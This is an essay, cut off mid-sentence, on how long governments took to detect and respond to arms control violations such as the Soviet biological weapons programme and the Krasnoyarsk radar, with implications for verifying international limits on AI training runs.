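# How long it has taken to respond to detected arms control violations, and what that implies for limits on AI training

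## What detection, violation and effective response mean

Arms control agreements limit the weapons that states may build, test or deploy. Some bind two rivals, as the nuclear treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union did. Others bind most of the world, as the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has since 1970. Governments often break these agreements. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) looks back over more than a century and describes agreements that nobody ever violated as "rare indeed".

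A government can continue a violation after another government detects it. If a satellite photographs a forbidden missile, the state that built it still has the missile and can keep building while other governments work out what the photograph shows and what they are prepared to do about it.

The delay bears on artificial intelligence because some researchers have proposed international limits on how states and companies train AI models. A training run is the continuous computation that produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and a large one can last months. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) imagines an agreement among the leading AI countries under which any training run with certain high-risk characteristics would need an independent auditor's approval in advance. Baker argues that defection would become much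 more likely unless states could detect it quickly and reliably. The study covers only detection, but arms control has also left a long record of what governments do after they detect a violation and how fast they do it.

### Who checks, and who judges

*Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf, 2011) defines verification as the process one country uses to assess whether another is complying with an agreement. The process starts with the treaty text, which sets out what is allowed. Monitoring collects data, which analysts use to build a picture of the other side's forces. Political leaders then decide whether that picture shows a breach and, if so, how to respond.

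Much of the monitoring is done by national technical means, the satellites and other remote sensors that a state uses to check another state's compliance from outside its territory. Woolf notes that the United States and Russia would run these systems with or without a treaty, because the systems supply ordinary military intelligence. In treaties from 1972 on, each side promised not to interfere with the other's sensors and not to hide its forces in ways that would impede them. By the end of the 1970s the sensors were already good. The Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), a paper that two Ohio State academics prepared for a mock Senate hearing, put the resolution of the newest American satellite cameras close to the atmospheric limit of six inches to a foot from 100 miles up. It also described infrared sensors that worked at night, radar that worked through cloud, and satellites that intercepted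 the data Soviet missiles transmitted during tests.

Inspectors can examine places that satellites cannot see. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a whole class of American and Soviet missiles, was the first to give inspectors extensive access on both countries' territory. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna, carries out inspections of nuclear material. States that have renounced nuclear weapons declare to the IAEA how much nuclear material they hold and where. To check that nobody uses this material for weapons, the agency carries out accounting, inspections and monitoring, which are together called safeguards. It depends partly on voluntary tips from national intelligence services to find secret sites.

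Baker's tally of how well monitoring has worked is fairly encouraging. The strongest widely used system of each type (for non-proliferation, for the US–Soviet treaties and for nuclear test bans) has no known major failure, though each faced at most a few serious attempts to evade it. Weaker earlier systems did fail. For example, IAEA inspectors who concentrated on declared facilities repeatedly missed undeclared ones. The tally also can't include undiscovered violations.

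Under the US–Soviet and US–Russian treaties, each party decided for itself whether the other had complied. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, point out that these treaties created no independent organisation to settle disputes or enforce the rules. Instead, the two sides could raise suspicious activity in consultative commissions and try to resolve it there. A party that was still unsatisfied could withdraw. New START, the last of these treaties, has expired, and the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that this leaves no treaty cap on strategic nuclear weapons for the first time since 1972.

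A finding is a formal judgement, by a government or an international body, that a violation has occurred. In the United States, Congress requires the State Department to assess other countries' compliance. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2009), officials there weigh a country's actions against its obligations, and hedge with phrases such as "likely violation" when the evidence is unclear. The department's *2020 compliance report* warned that an assessment "may take significant time", because much of the evidence is highly classified and some states conceal their activity very skilfully.

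For safeguards, the 35 member governments on the IAEA's Board of Governors decide, by vote if necessary, whether inspectors' findings amount to noncompliance. The Board can then report the noncompliant state to the United Nations Security Council, which diplomats call a referral.

Neither arrangement can compel a state to comply. A party to a bilateral treaty can complain, retaliate or leave, but it cannot order its rival to dismantle anything. The Mershon Center paper says of the 1979 strategic arms treaty that there was "no impartial judge with compulsory jurisdiction". The IAEA has inspectors but no troops, and only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, which any of its five permanent members can veto.

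### Why detection alone does not deter

Fred Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, worked on this problem before most of these treaties existed. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), a study for the RAND Corporation, he argued that the risk of detection deters a potential violator only if the violator fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. He brought the argument to a wider readership in *After Detection* (1961), an article in Foreign Affairs.

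In a simple model, a party has reason to cheat whenever G > pL, where G is what it gains from the violation, p is the chance that others detect it, and L is what it then loses. Better satellites and more inspectors can raise p to at most 1, and if L is close to zero, even certain detection deters nobody. Delay lowers L, because a penalty that comes after years of undisturbed gain weighs less than an immediate one.

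Iklé examined four consequences that could make up L. He thought world opinion had little effect. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) quotes his explanation: "one reason world opinion is so impotent is that memory is so short". The political reaction of the injured country, including economic sanctions, might restrain a cautious violator more than an adventurous one. But Iklé expected such pressure to fade, since the injured government may value its long-term policies more than punishing an evasion that has already succeeded.

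The injured country can also take military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, for instance by building the weapons it had given up. These measures alone are a weak deterrent. Iklé summed up the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even", because the violator gains an advantage if the cheating goes undetected and otherwise ends up roughly where it would have been anyway.

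The remaining measures go beyond restoration, such as a renewed military build-up that reverses the violator's position over the long run. These can leave the violator worse off than if it had complied, but they also require what Iklé called a "double sacrifice" from the injured side: a heavier economic burden for defence and the risk of a faster arms competition. A violator may well doubt that its rival will accept either.

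The later record mostly supports him. Koch and colleagues studied four long disputes: Germany under the Versailles Treaty, the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, Iraq after 1991, and North Korea. The threat of detection did not prevent the violation in any of them, and only the radar dispute was resolved peacefully. Soviet leaders expected the United States to see the radar but built it anyway because they assumed they could live with the response. In the terms above, p was high and L was small. Fear of a response did have some effect on Germany and Iraq, which made partial concessions once caught. Koch and colleagues themselves raise the objection that every case they studied involves cheating. The sample therefore excludes any violations that governments decided against because they feared the response.

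Roberts was somewhat more hopeful. By 2001 many treaties had compliance bodies, which Iklé had not foreseen, and the American negotiator Robert Gallucci said sanctions played an important part in moving North Korea's leaders during the 1990s crisis. But the newer treaties had many members, and Roberts found that states took little interest in punishing violations that did not endanger them. Middle Eastern governments, for example, did little about North Korea, and East Asian governments did little about Iraq.

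### The "in time to respond" standard

In the 1970s, American officials called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they had high confidence of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the risk. The Reagan administration thought this standard too lax, because Soviet violations with no military effect could still do political harm, and it asked for "effective" verification instead. Woolf observes that the two standards were similar in practice.

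Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser and negotiator, gave the best-known statement of the standard in his 1988 testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on the INF Treaty. He said that if the other side went beyond the treaty's limits in any militarily significant way, the United States should be able to detect it "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit". Secretary of State James Baker later widened the test to cover "patterns of marginal violations", as Ford (2009) recounts in *FMCT Verification*. The committee's 2010 report on New START, *Senate Executive Report 111-6*, cites Nitze's definition alongside a similar test from Defense Secretary Robert Gates, who wanted detection and response to come "well before such an attempt threatened U.S. national security".

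Nitze's test combines detection time and response time. Let D be the time from the start of the violation until somebody detects it, and R the time from detection until a response denies the violator the benefit. Let W be the response window, the time after the violation starts during which a response can still deny that benefit. The test is whether D + R ≤ W. A monitoring system that finds every violation within a week still fails if governments need ten years to respond and the violator needs five to benefit.

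W was long during the Cold War. The Mershon Center paper estimated that a major weapons programme took ten years or more from research to deployment, and American sensors could observe four of its stages (development, testing, production and deployment). If the chance of detection at each stage were only 50 percent, a programme would escape detection at all four with a probability of 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent. That figure assumes the stages are independent and is probably too low, because a state that hides one stage well is likely to hide the next one well too. The length of the programme matters more than this probability, because even analysts who first noticed a programme in its sixth year would have left their government about four years to act. A training run that lasts months would leave much less time.

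The window also depends on how large a violation must be to matter militarily. Ford reasoned in 2009 that China, which then had perhaps 200 to 300 nuclear weapons, could secretly make material for another 30 without upsetting the strategic balance. For a state with no nuclear weapons, material for one or two is significant. Ford argued that in a world that had abolished nuclear weapons, a violation would become militarily significant almost immediately.

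Officials can call a treaty verifiable without promising to act on a violation. Woolf recalls that many analysts in the 1970s and 1980s expected the United States to do nothing about Soviet cheating, because they thought it lacked either the military means or the political will. Defence officials who supported New START could partly answer such doubts, because the treaty let the United States keep warheads in storage and spare room on its missiles to carry them. Preparing a response before a violation occurs is one way to keep R short.

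### Three intervals, and what counts as a response

To compare one case with another, the dates have to mean the same thing in each. The first indication is the date on which a government or inspectorate first held evidence that pointed to the violation. Three intervals follow from it:

- **Detection lag** is the time from the start of the violation to the first indication.
- **Time to action** is the time from the first indication to the first measure that imposes a real cost on the violator or offsets its gain.
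- **Time to remedy** is the time from the first indication until the violator reverses the violation or others cancel its benefit. If neither has happened, the case is "open".

An invented example shows how they work. State A has promised state B not to build a certain missile.

| Date | Event | What it marks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2030 | A starts building the missile | Start of the violation |
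| 1 September 2030 | B's satellite photographs the factory | First indication; detection lag of 6 months |
| 1 December 2030 | B protests in the treaty's commission | No interval ends |
| 1 September 2031 | B publishes a finding | No interval ends |
| 1 March 2032 | B's sanctions on A take effect | Time to action of 18 months |
| 1 March 2033 | A's missiles enter service | Response window closes after 36 months |
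| 1 September 2034 | A destroys the missiles | Time to remedy of 48 months |

B acted 24 months after the violation began, a year before the missiles were ready. But the remedy took 54 months from the start of the violation, so A had working missiles for a year and a half. B acted inside the window but failed Nitze's test because the sanctions did not stop the missiles from entering service. Time to action is therefore an easier test to pass than Nitze's. A government cannot deny the violator the benefit if its first real measure comes after the window has closed, and it may fail to even if it acts sooner.

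Real cases are harder to date, mainly because governments keep early intelligence secret. If analysts had evidence before the earliest date on the public record, the detection lag was shorter than it looks and the time to action was longer, but the sum of the two is the same.

The protest and the finding do not end an interval, because neither changes A's position. A diplomat can deliver a protest within days, with almost no burden on either side, so counting protests would make nearly every response look fast.

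A fair objection is that publicity sometimes works. When the Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention, the U.S. Senate committee wrote in 2010, the United States could do little except publicise the evidence and prepare for possible biological attacks in a war. The publicity hurt Soviet prestige, and eventually the huge research and production network that had operated under civilian cover was gone or doing acceptable work, though concerns about Russian military laboratories remained. Time to remedy covers this kind of reversal, whatever caused it. A finding can also make sanctions possible, but then the sanctions are the response, and the time to action runs until they take effect.

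## The stages between a first indication and a response

A five-year delay can mean that analysts spent five years arguing over photographs, or that they were sure within a month and ministers then did nothing. More satellites would help only in the first case. A researcher can tell the two apart by dividing the delay into stages and dating the end of each from a document written at the time.

### Nine stages

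| Stage | What causes delay | Document that usually dates it | Who can stop the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Interpret the evidence | It also fits an innocent explanation | Intelligence report | Analysts who think it too weak |
| 2. Reach an internal finding | Agencies disagree about facts or law | Interagency assessment | An agency whose agreement is necessary |
| 3. Decide what to disclose | Disclosure could expose a source | Declassified briefing or public report | Intelligence chiefs |
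| 4. Confront the violator in private | Denials and requests for detail | Diplomatic cable | A leader with other priorities, or the violator |
| 5. Persuade allies | They want proof, or have other interests | Joint statement | An ally whose help is essential |
| 6. Go to the formal body | Meeting calendars and votes | Resolution or voting record | A majority, or one state with a veto |
| 7. Choose a measure | Every option has a cost | Decision memorandum | The head of government |
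| 8. Carry it out | Legal notice, funding, construction | Law, order or deployment notice | A legislature or court |
| 9. Wait for its effect | The violator can bear the cost | Inspection report | The violator |

Time to action ends with stage 8, when the measure takes effect, and time to remedy ends with stage 9. For each stage, the researcher records when it began and when it ended, or writes "never" if it did not end. Some cases skip stages, since a government that acts alone does not need allies or a vote. Others repeat stages, usually because new evidence turns up or the violator denies the violation.

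Stage 2 can be slow because officials have to settle the law as well as the facts. The State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) records a "compliance concern" instead of a finding when officials suspect a violation but are unsure of the facts or the law. A case can remain a concern for years. In 2011 and 2012, officials detailed their concerns about Burma's past nuclear work, and they still had them in 2025. The department also needs the Director of National Intelligence to concur, and it consults the defence and energy secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The April 2025 edition covered events in 2024, so an event in January 2024 could take fifteen months to appear.

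Stage 3 affects the two stages after it. A photograph can reveal how sharp the camera is, and a transcript can identify whoever supplied it, so officials may withhold evidence even from the state they accuse. Allies then have to take the accusation on trust. In *The Enduring Complexity of Compliance Disputes*, Stefanovich writes that Russia says the United States withheld evidence from it in the dispute over the 9M729 missile.

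Legal conditions can slow stages 7 and 8 even when the measure is simple. In 2023 the United States answered Russian violations of New START by withholding data updates, notifications and missile telemetry, and keeping Russian inspectors out. The State Department called these steps lawful countermeasures, which under international law had to be announced in advance, proportionate and reversible.

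### Which stages can overlap

Some stages have to happen in order. Officials can't make a finding before analysts have interpreted the evidence, and they can't carry out a measure they haven't chosen. But many of the stages in between can overlap. Once a government has a finding, its diplomats can confront the violator while intelligence officers prepare evidence for allies and other officials draft sanctions.

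The invented case below illustrates how much time overlapping the stages saves. Disclosure, private confrontation and the choice of a measure all start in month 6 when the stages overlap. Allies still wait for the disclosed evidence, and the formal body still waits for the allies.

| Stage | Months needed | Ends in month (one at a time) | Ends in month (with overlap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpret | 4 | 4 | 4 |
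| Find | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Disclose | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Confront in private | 6 | 15 | 12 |
| Persuade allies | 4 | 19 | 13 |
| Formal body | 5 | 24 | 18 |
| Choose a measure | 3 | 27 | 9 |
| Carry it out | 2 | 29 | 20 |
| Wait for its effect | 12 | 41 | 32 |

Time to action falls from 29 months to 20, and time to remedy from 41 to 32. The nine months saved are the six months of private talks and the three months spent choosing a measure. These now add no time because they overlap with disclosure and alliance work, which take longer.

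The longest chain of consecutive stages determines when the measure takes effect. If diplomats cut their talks with the violator from six months to one, the measure would still take effect in month 20. If intelligence officers cleared their evidence a month sooner, it would take effect in month 19.

Overlapping the stages also has a drawback, because the more allies a government briefs while it is still talking to the violator, the more likely the talks are to leak.

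### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons but allows work with dangerous microbes for defence and other peaceful purposes. It has no inspectorate. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began building Biopreparat, a huge weapons research organisation with a civilian cover (Hoffman, 2010, *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*).

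An anthrax outbreak that began in April 1979 killed at least 68 people in the closed Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Much later, people who had worked in the Soviet biological weapons programme explained that maintenance staff at a military site, Compound 19, had failed to replace a vent filter.

*Interpretation and finding.* *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) collects the declassified American records. On 15 October 1979 CIA analysts summarised a Soviet émigré's account of 40 to 60 deaths. They considered a weapons accident one possible explanation but thought the evidence insufficient to blame an illegal stockpile. Early in 1980 further émigré reports described an explosion at a military installation. Analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepted signals that the United States had collected in spring 1979, when no one had recognised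 what they meant. They found signs of roadblocks, decontamination trucks around Compound 19 and a visit by the Soviet defence minister.

By mid-March 1980, the agencies had concluded in the Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Assessment* that the site held more of the agent than peaceful work would need. They inferred this from the nature of the accident and the number of victims. All but the State Department concluded that an active weapons programme at the site was highly probable. The State Department agreed that the accident pointed to weapons stocks but saw too little evidence of current production.

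The United States first confronted the Soviet Union about the outbreak on 17 March, when its ambassador raised the matter in Moscow, two days after Washington had cabled him the assessment. A conference to review the convention was due to end in Geneva on 21 March, and American diplomats wanted to raise the outbreak before then. On 20 March the Soviet official Viktor Komplektov replied that people had eaten meat from infected cattle and that the authorities had imposed no quarantine (State Department, *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, 1980). He also complained that the ambassador's words had reached the press within 24 hours. By then a State Department spokesman had spoken publicly of "disturbing indications", according to Time's *Infected meat or a weapon*.

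The process had taken five months up to this point, and then it stalled. In October 1980 Secretary of State Muskie asked the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, for talks between experts and hinted at multilateral action. According to *Message From Secretary of State Muskie to President Carter*, Dobrynin answered that the two sides had discussed Sverdlovsk "hundreds of times" and that he saw no use in continuing.

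*The formal body and the choice of a measure.* A year later, American officials had made six formal protests without getting a satisfactory explanation. *CBW SIG Issues* (1981), an options paper for senior officials, recommended more publicity at the United Nations and a meeting of the convention's members. It left two stronger remedies for later. The United States could complain to the Security Council, where the drafters were certain of a Soviet veto, or withdraw from the convention. Withdrawal would probably have done little harm to the Soviet Union, since it would only have freed the United States to build weapons it had renounced on its own in 1969.

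Beecher (1980), in *US rejects Soviet anthrax claim*, reported that American officials had considered asking for neutral scientists to inspect the site. Some feared that the Soviets would clear it out first and leave the United States looking foolish, so the CIA was studying how quickly they could do so. The convention also allows states to call a formal consultative meeting, but no government did so in this dispute. As of December 2022, states had called only two such meetings, at Cuba's request in 1997 and Russia's in 2022, according to UnHerd (2022).

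*Persuading others.* Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and long-standing opponent of biological weapons, was sceptical when the CIA asked him to examine its case. The sources were mostly second-hand accounts from Soviet doctors, and an American professor then living in Sverdlovsk had noticed nothing unusual. Other scientists pointed out that even a real leak might have come from permitted defensive research. The United States also hurt its credibility in 1981 by accusing the Soviets and their allies of using fungal toxins in Southeast Asia, a charge that later investigations did not substantiate.

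From 1984 the US government told Congress and the public every year that the Soviet Union was violating the convention. At a 1986 conference a Soviet official mentioned a report on the outbreak, but a State Department cable (1988) records that by July 1988 the Americans had received only two and a half pages. The US embassy in Moscow told the State Department that when an American diplomat pressed for more that month and left an unsigned paper, his Soviet counterpart asked whether it was an "official" request.

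Soviet scientists were more forthcoming in public. In April 1988 they presented their tainted-meat account of the 1979 anthrax outbreak at meetings in the United States, beginning at the National Academy of Sciences. Einsel (1988) described the meetings to the CIA's deputy director in *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak*. Meselson called the account "completely plausible". According to a State Department cable, he had been more careful that January, when he told American diplomats that whether it was truthful was another question.

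*Second confrontation.* In late October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain and described the programme from the inside. According to Hoffman, President Bush did not raise the subject when he met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at Malta in early December. The future of Germany and Gorbachev's weakening position at home were more pressing. Hoffman also reports that the Soviet foreign ministry proposed in January 1990 to offer the Americans some information, but backed down on 11 January, the day after the defence minister objected.

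On 14 May 1990, six and a half months after the defection, the British and American ambassadors delivered a joint protest. It prompted Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for military industry, to send Gorbachev a selective account of the programme the next day. But on 1 August the Soviet foreign minister still told his American counterpart, "We have no biological weapons." Western experts made their first visits in January 1991 and came away more suspicious.

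*The admission.* The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. In February 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's new president, privately told Bush that the American accusations were true. Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief in the Sverdlovsk region during the outbreak and believed that the KGB and the army had lied to him about it. He banned the programme on 11 April and made his admission public on 27 May. Russian officials confirmed the programme's existence to the Americans and British in Moscow on 10 and 11 September. *Russia Commits to End Biological Weapons Program* (Dybvik 1992) gives the terms of the resulting trilateral agreement, which allowed visitors to suspect sites to go anywhere in the facility, take samples, interview staff and record what they saw.

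*The scientific answer.* The admission also let Meselson's team into Sverdlovsk, in June 1992 and again in August 1993. Their study, *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running south from the military site. Livestock had died farther along the same line, which matched the wind direction just before the outbreak. This pattern ruled out tainted meat as the cause.

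The study did not settle how much anthrax had escaped. Meselson estimated between a few milligrams and a gram, which defensive research could explain, while American intelligence analysts thought it must have been pounds. The 1980 finding had depended on a large quantity, so the amount mattered to whether there had been a violation as well as to the epidemiology, though Yeltsin had already conceded the violation.

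| Stage | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation and internal finding | 15 October 1979 to mid-March 1980 | 5 months |
| Disclosure | Public charge about 18 March 1980; yearly public findings from 1984 | Days for the charge, about 4 years for the first yearly finding |
| Private confrontation | 17 March 1980 to February 1992 | Almost 12 years |
| Persuading allies | Pasechnik's defection to the joint protest of 14 May 1990 | 6½ months |
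| Formal body | Never reached the Security Council | None |
| Choosing a measure | Options paper of October 1981 | No costly measure chosen |
| Carrying it out | Never | None |
| Effect | Yeltsin's ban of 11 April 1992 | 12½ years from the first indication |

Private confrontation took years, mainly because Washington had no serious penalty to impose if the talks failed. The scientific dispute lasted even longer, but it did not delay the remedy. A firm answer in 1982 would have made allies easier to persuade, but it would not have removed the veto or made withdrawal more useful. Better evidence did help with access. Pasechnik's account led to a protest that reached Gorbachev within a day and to visits eight months later, although it didn't end the concealment.

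Time to action never ended, unless American preparations against biological attack count as action. They would count if they offset enough of the Soviet gain, but they have no clear starting date. Meanwhile the programme grew. After the accident, the Soviets set up a new plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan that could produce an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days.

Western pressure may have contributed to the outcome in 1992. A senior American official told Dybvik's agency that Russia's leaders understood their conduct would affect other agreements, including the new treaty on strategic weapons. But the change of government probably mattered more, since Gorbachev had faced much the same pressure and, in that official's word, had "ducked" the issue.

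Even the end date is uncertain. In November 1994 a British minister told Parliament that the three governments were still holding talks to establish confidence in Russian compliance (Hansard, 1994). *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (Ford, 2020) quotes the American judgement of 2005 that Russia "continues to maintain an offensive BW program". By 2010 the United States had found no sign of a prohibited purpose in Russia's recent research but was still unsure whether Russia had met its obligations. The ban of April 1992 is therefore the earliest defensible date for a remedy, and on a stricter reading no end date can be set.

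### Two common timing errors

People who time such cases often start the clock at the public accusation. State Department historians, for example, write of a "belated discovery in 1980", although the CIA had reported on the outbreak in October 1979. They also often stop it at the first protest, as if a protest were a response. The Soviet case gives very different answers depending on which dates they use:

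| Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public charge, about 18 March 1980 | First protest, 17 March 1980 | Minus 1 day |
| CIA report, 15 October 1979 | First protest, 17 March 1980 | 5 months |
| Public charge, about 18 March 1980 | Yeltsin's ban, 11 April 1992 | 12 years 1 month |
| CIA report, 15 October 1979 | Yeltsin's ban, 11 April 1992 | 12 years 6 months |

If both errors are made, the response is dated before the accusation. Stopping at the protest is the larger error in this case, since it leaves out twelve years. Starting late leaves out only five months, but in a dispute that lasted one year, five months would be a large share of the total.

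The first indication may have come earlier still. The CIA's report of October 1979 was titled "Additional Rumors", which suggests that it was not the first. Beecher's sources said that American intelligence had learned of the incident shortly after it happened. They also said that satellite photographs from 1975 had suggested that the Soviets were expanding germ weapons plants at Sverdlovsk and two other places. Officials thought the photographs inconclusive and did not raise them with Moscow, partly to protect détente. If that newspaper account is right, the first indication of the programme came in 1975, and Yeltsin's ban followed 16 or 17 years later.

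## The Krasnoyarsk radar, 1983 to 1989

In July 1983 American analysts found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. Nobody disputed its existence, location or orientation, but the Soviet government took more than six years to agree to tear it down without conditions.

### The radar rule

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty on 26 May 1972. It banned any nationwide defence against long-range missiles and let each country defend only two sites, a limit that was cut to one in 1974. Each government thereby accepted that the other could always retaliate.

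A nationwide missile defence needs large radars to track incoming warheads and guide interceptors towards them. These radars took longer to build than any other part of the system, often years, so the negotiators restricted them to gain more warning if either side began building such a defence. Under Article VI(b), any new early-warning radar had to be on the edge of the country and face outward. It could then detect approaching missiles, but could not track them or guide interceptors over the interior.

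An agreed statement attached to the treaty restricted large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically and can follow many objects at once. It allowed them only at permitted missile defence sites and test ranges, or for early warning from a country's periphery, tracking objects in space, or checking treaty compliance. The State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 313*, a set of instructions that President Reagan approved in August 1988, explains why American officials thought the Krasnoyarsk radar fitted none of these categories. The radar stood more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced northeast across 4,600 kilometres of Soviet territory.

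### Why the Soviet Union chose the site

Soviet planners wanted to close a gap in their early-warning coverage to the northeast. A legal site such as Norilsk, in the far north, had harsh weather and no infrastructure for construction. Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov, who took part in Soviet arms control policy, later described the decision in a book that Michael Krepon quotes in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019). After much internal debate, Defence Minister Dmitri Ustinov and the General Staff swung the decision to Krasnoyarsk. "The economic rationale proved the determining factor," the two men wrote, and nobody imagined the political trouble that would follow.

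Michael Rühle, a NATO official writing in a personal capacity in Asia Times, gives a less innocent account. He writes that senior Soviet officials privately admitted to a calculated violation, and that they hoped counter-charges against the United States would let them finish the radar. The two accounts are compatible, because the planners could have chosen the site to save money and also expected a mild response.

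### Discovery and denial

Analysts identified the radar, one of five known examples of its type, in July 1983, according to a declassified CIA report. They compared the tilt of its antennas and the pace of its construction with those of the other four. Builders had already been at work for several years when analysts found it, according to the Los Angeles Times' March 1985 report *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*, which blamed the late discovery on cloud and the long Siberian winter nights.

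American officials raised the radar with the Soviet side that same month, and later in 1983 they took it to the Standing Consultative Commission, the private US–Soviet body in Geneva that handled complaints under the 1972 agreements. Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating* recounts that before Reagan took office, the Soviets had either explained or stopped the practices the Americans challenged there. But Richard Perle, an assistant defence secretary, thought the earlier settlements had accepted Soviet violations. He called the commission "a technical forum to deal with ambiguities".

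On 23 January 1984 Reagan sent Congress a report on Soviet noncompliance that included a finding on the radar. His covering message said the report followed "a careful review of many months" (Reagan Library, 1984).

The Soviet Union said that the radar tracked objects in space, which the treaty allowed. This claim was hard to dismiss on legal grounds because the negotiators had not defined in 1972 how a space-tracking radar differed from an early-warning one. An American negotiator wrote in 1988, in the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva*, that this omission had provided the Soviet "cover story".

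The claim was technically weak. The antennas pointed at the horizon, where missiles first appear, which was too low for good long-range coverage of space. The radar could not observe spacecraft launched from the existing Soviet ranges as they entered orbit or landed, and would only occasionally detect satellites in medium or high orbits. Other Soviet radars did this work better. Podvig and Woolf report that Soviet representatives eventually conceded in the commission that the radar was poorly suited to tracking space objects.

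In April 1987 *Jane's Defence Weekly* published a commercial satellite photograph of the site. The photograph appeared to confirm the American charge, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987). That September the Soviets let three members of Congress visit. The visitors found an 11-storey transmitter building and a 30-storey receiver building, still without electronics. They judged the radar unlikely to manage a missile defence battle and questioned its value for tracking objects in space. But they agreed that its location and direction conflicted with the treaty.

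The Soviet Union stopped construction the next month. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reports that the arms negotiator Viktor Karpov confirmed in July 1988 that the moratorium was in force, so a later article in the same newspaper must be wrong to date the halt to October 1988.

### The argument over a penalty

The United States had still not imposed a penalty. In 1985 Pentagon officials wanted "offsetting violations", the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted the Soviets to resolve earlier charges before any new agreement, and the State Department wanted clearer treaty language. Kenneth Adelman, director of the arms control agency, said that Soviet noncompliance had not yet harmed American security.

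By July 1988 Reagan's advisers were debating whether to call the radar a "material breach", a violation serious enough to let the United States suspend part or all of the treaty. Colin Powell, the national security adviser, sent Reagan a staff paper on the question, titled *Handling the Krasnoyarsk Radar Issue*. It reported that no agency had proposed suspending any part of the treaty and that the government had no specific military responses it wished to make. Some officials argued that declaring a breach and then doing nothing would look weak. Others asked what hope there was of action on less clear violations if the government would not call this one a material breach.

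Opponents of the declaration also argued that the response should be milder because years had already passed since the discovery and the Soviets had apparently stopped building.

Reagan did not declare a breach. As a penalty, his orders for the treaty's five-year review that August, in the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 312*, barred the United States from concluding any treaty on strategic arms or space defences while the radar stood. He also told the Pentagon, five years after the radar's discovery, to prepare a range of proportionate responses by 1 November, in enough detail for work to begin "without further study".

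The review ended in deadlock. American delegates had instructions to demand that the Soviets demolish both buildings and blow up their foundations.

### Thule and Fylingdales

The Soviet Union made counter-charges. The United States was replacing old early-warning radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England with large phased-array radars, and neither place is on the American periphery. By January 1986 Soviet negotiators had offered to halt work on the Krasnoyarsk radar if the United States did not modernise either site, according to the newspaper article *Reagan's brolly; Gorbachev's Galoshes*.

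The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records Secretary of State George Shultz and Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze arguing the point in September 1988. Shultz said that the treaty exempted radars already at the two sites and allowed modernisation. Karpov replied that none of the five radars there in 1972 was a phased array. He said the treaty barred either side from building new phased arrays above a certain power abroad, but would have allowed the United States to build them in Connecticut.

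When Shevardnadze asked whether the Greenland radar was a phased array, Shultz said he could not describe it, and Powell called the question irrelevant. Shevardnadze then suggested a Soviet visit to Thule. Shultz did not take up the suggestion and said "what you see is not as important as what we say".

Podvig and Woolf think the Soviet complaint had some technical merit, and Stefanovich argues that it deserves more attention in accounts of the dispute. The complaint still failed as a bargaining tool. Reagan's instructions ruled out any trade, and Karpov no longer mentioned the condition when he offered to dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar in July 1988. That radar would have been illegal even if both American radars were too.

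### From the offer to the demolition

Karpov's offer had a different condition. Shevardnadze told Shultz that the Soviet Union would dismantle the radar if the two countries agreed on a period during which neither would withdraw from the ABM Treaty. He preferred Gorbachev's newer proposal to turn the site into an international centre for space research. Shultz asked whether the radar would remain. If any of it did, the centre would not solve the problem.

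In *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, Nitze and Timbie gave Shultz two tests for any settlement. The site must lose its early-warning capability, and building a forbidden radar there must again take as long as the negotiators had assumed in 1972. The two antennas and their buildings therefore had to be removed, but the power supply and support structures might stay.

In a message to Congress on 2 December 1988, Reagan repeated that the United States could not conclude new strategic arms agreements until the violation was corrected (Reagan Library 1988). Later that month he met Gorbachev on Governors Island in New York. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from their lunch, Shultz said that interpreters had translated a word in Gorbachev's speech as "dismantle". Gorbachev confirmed the translation and called it another victory for Shultz, but also said he had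 handed the installation over to scientists.

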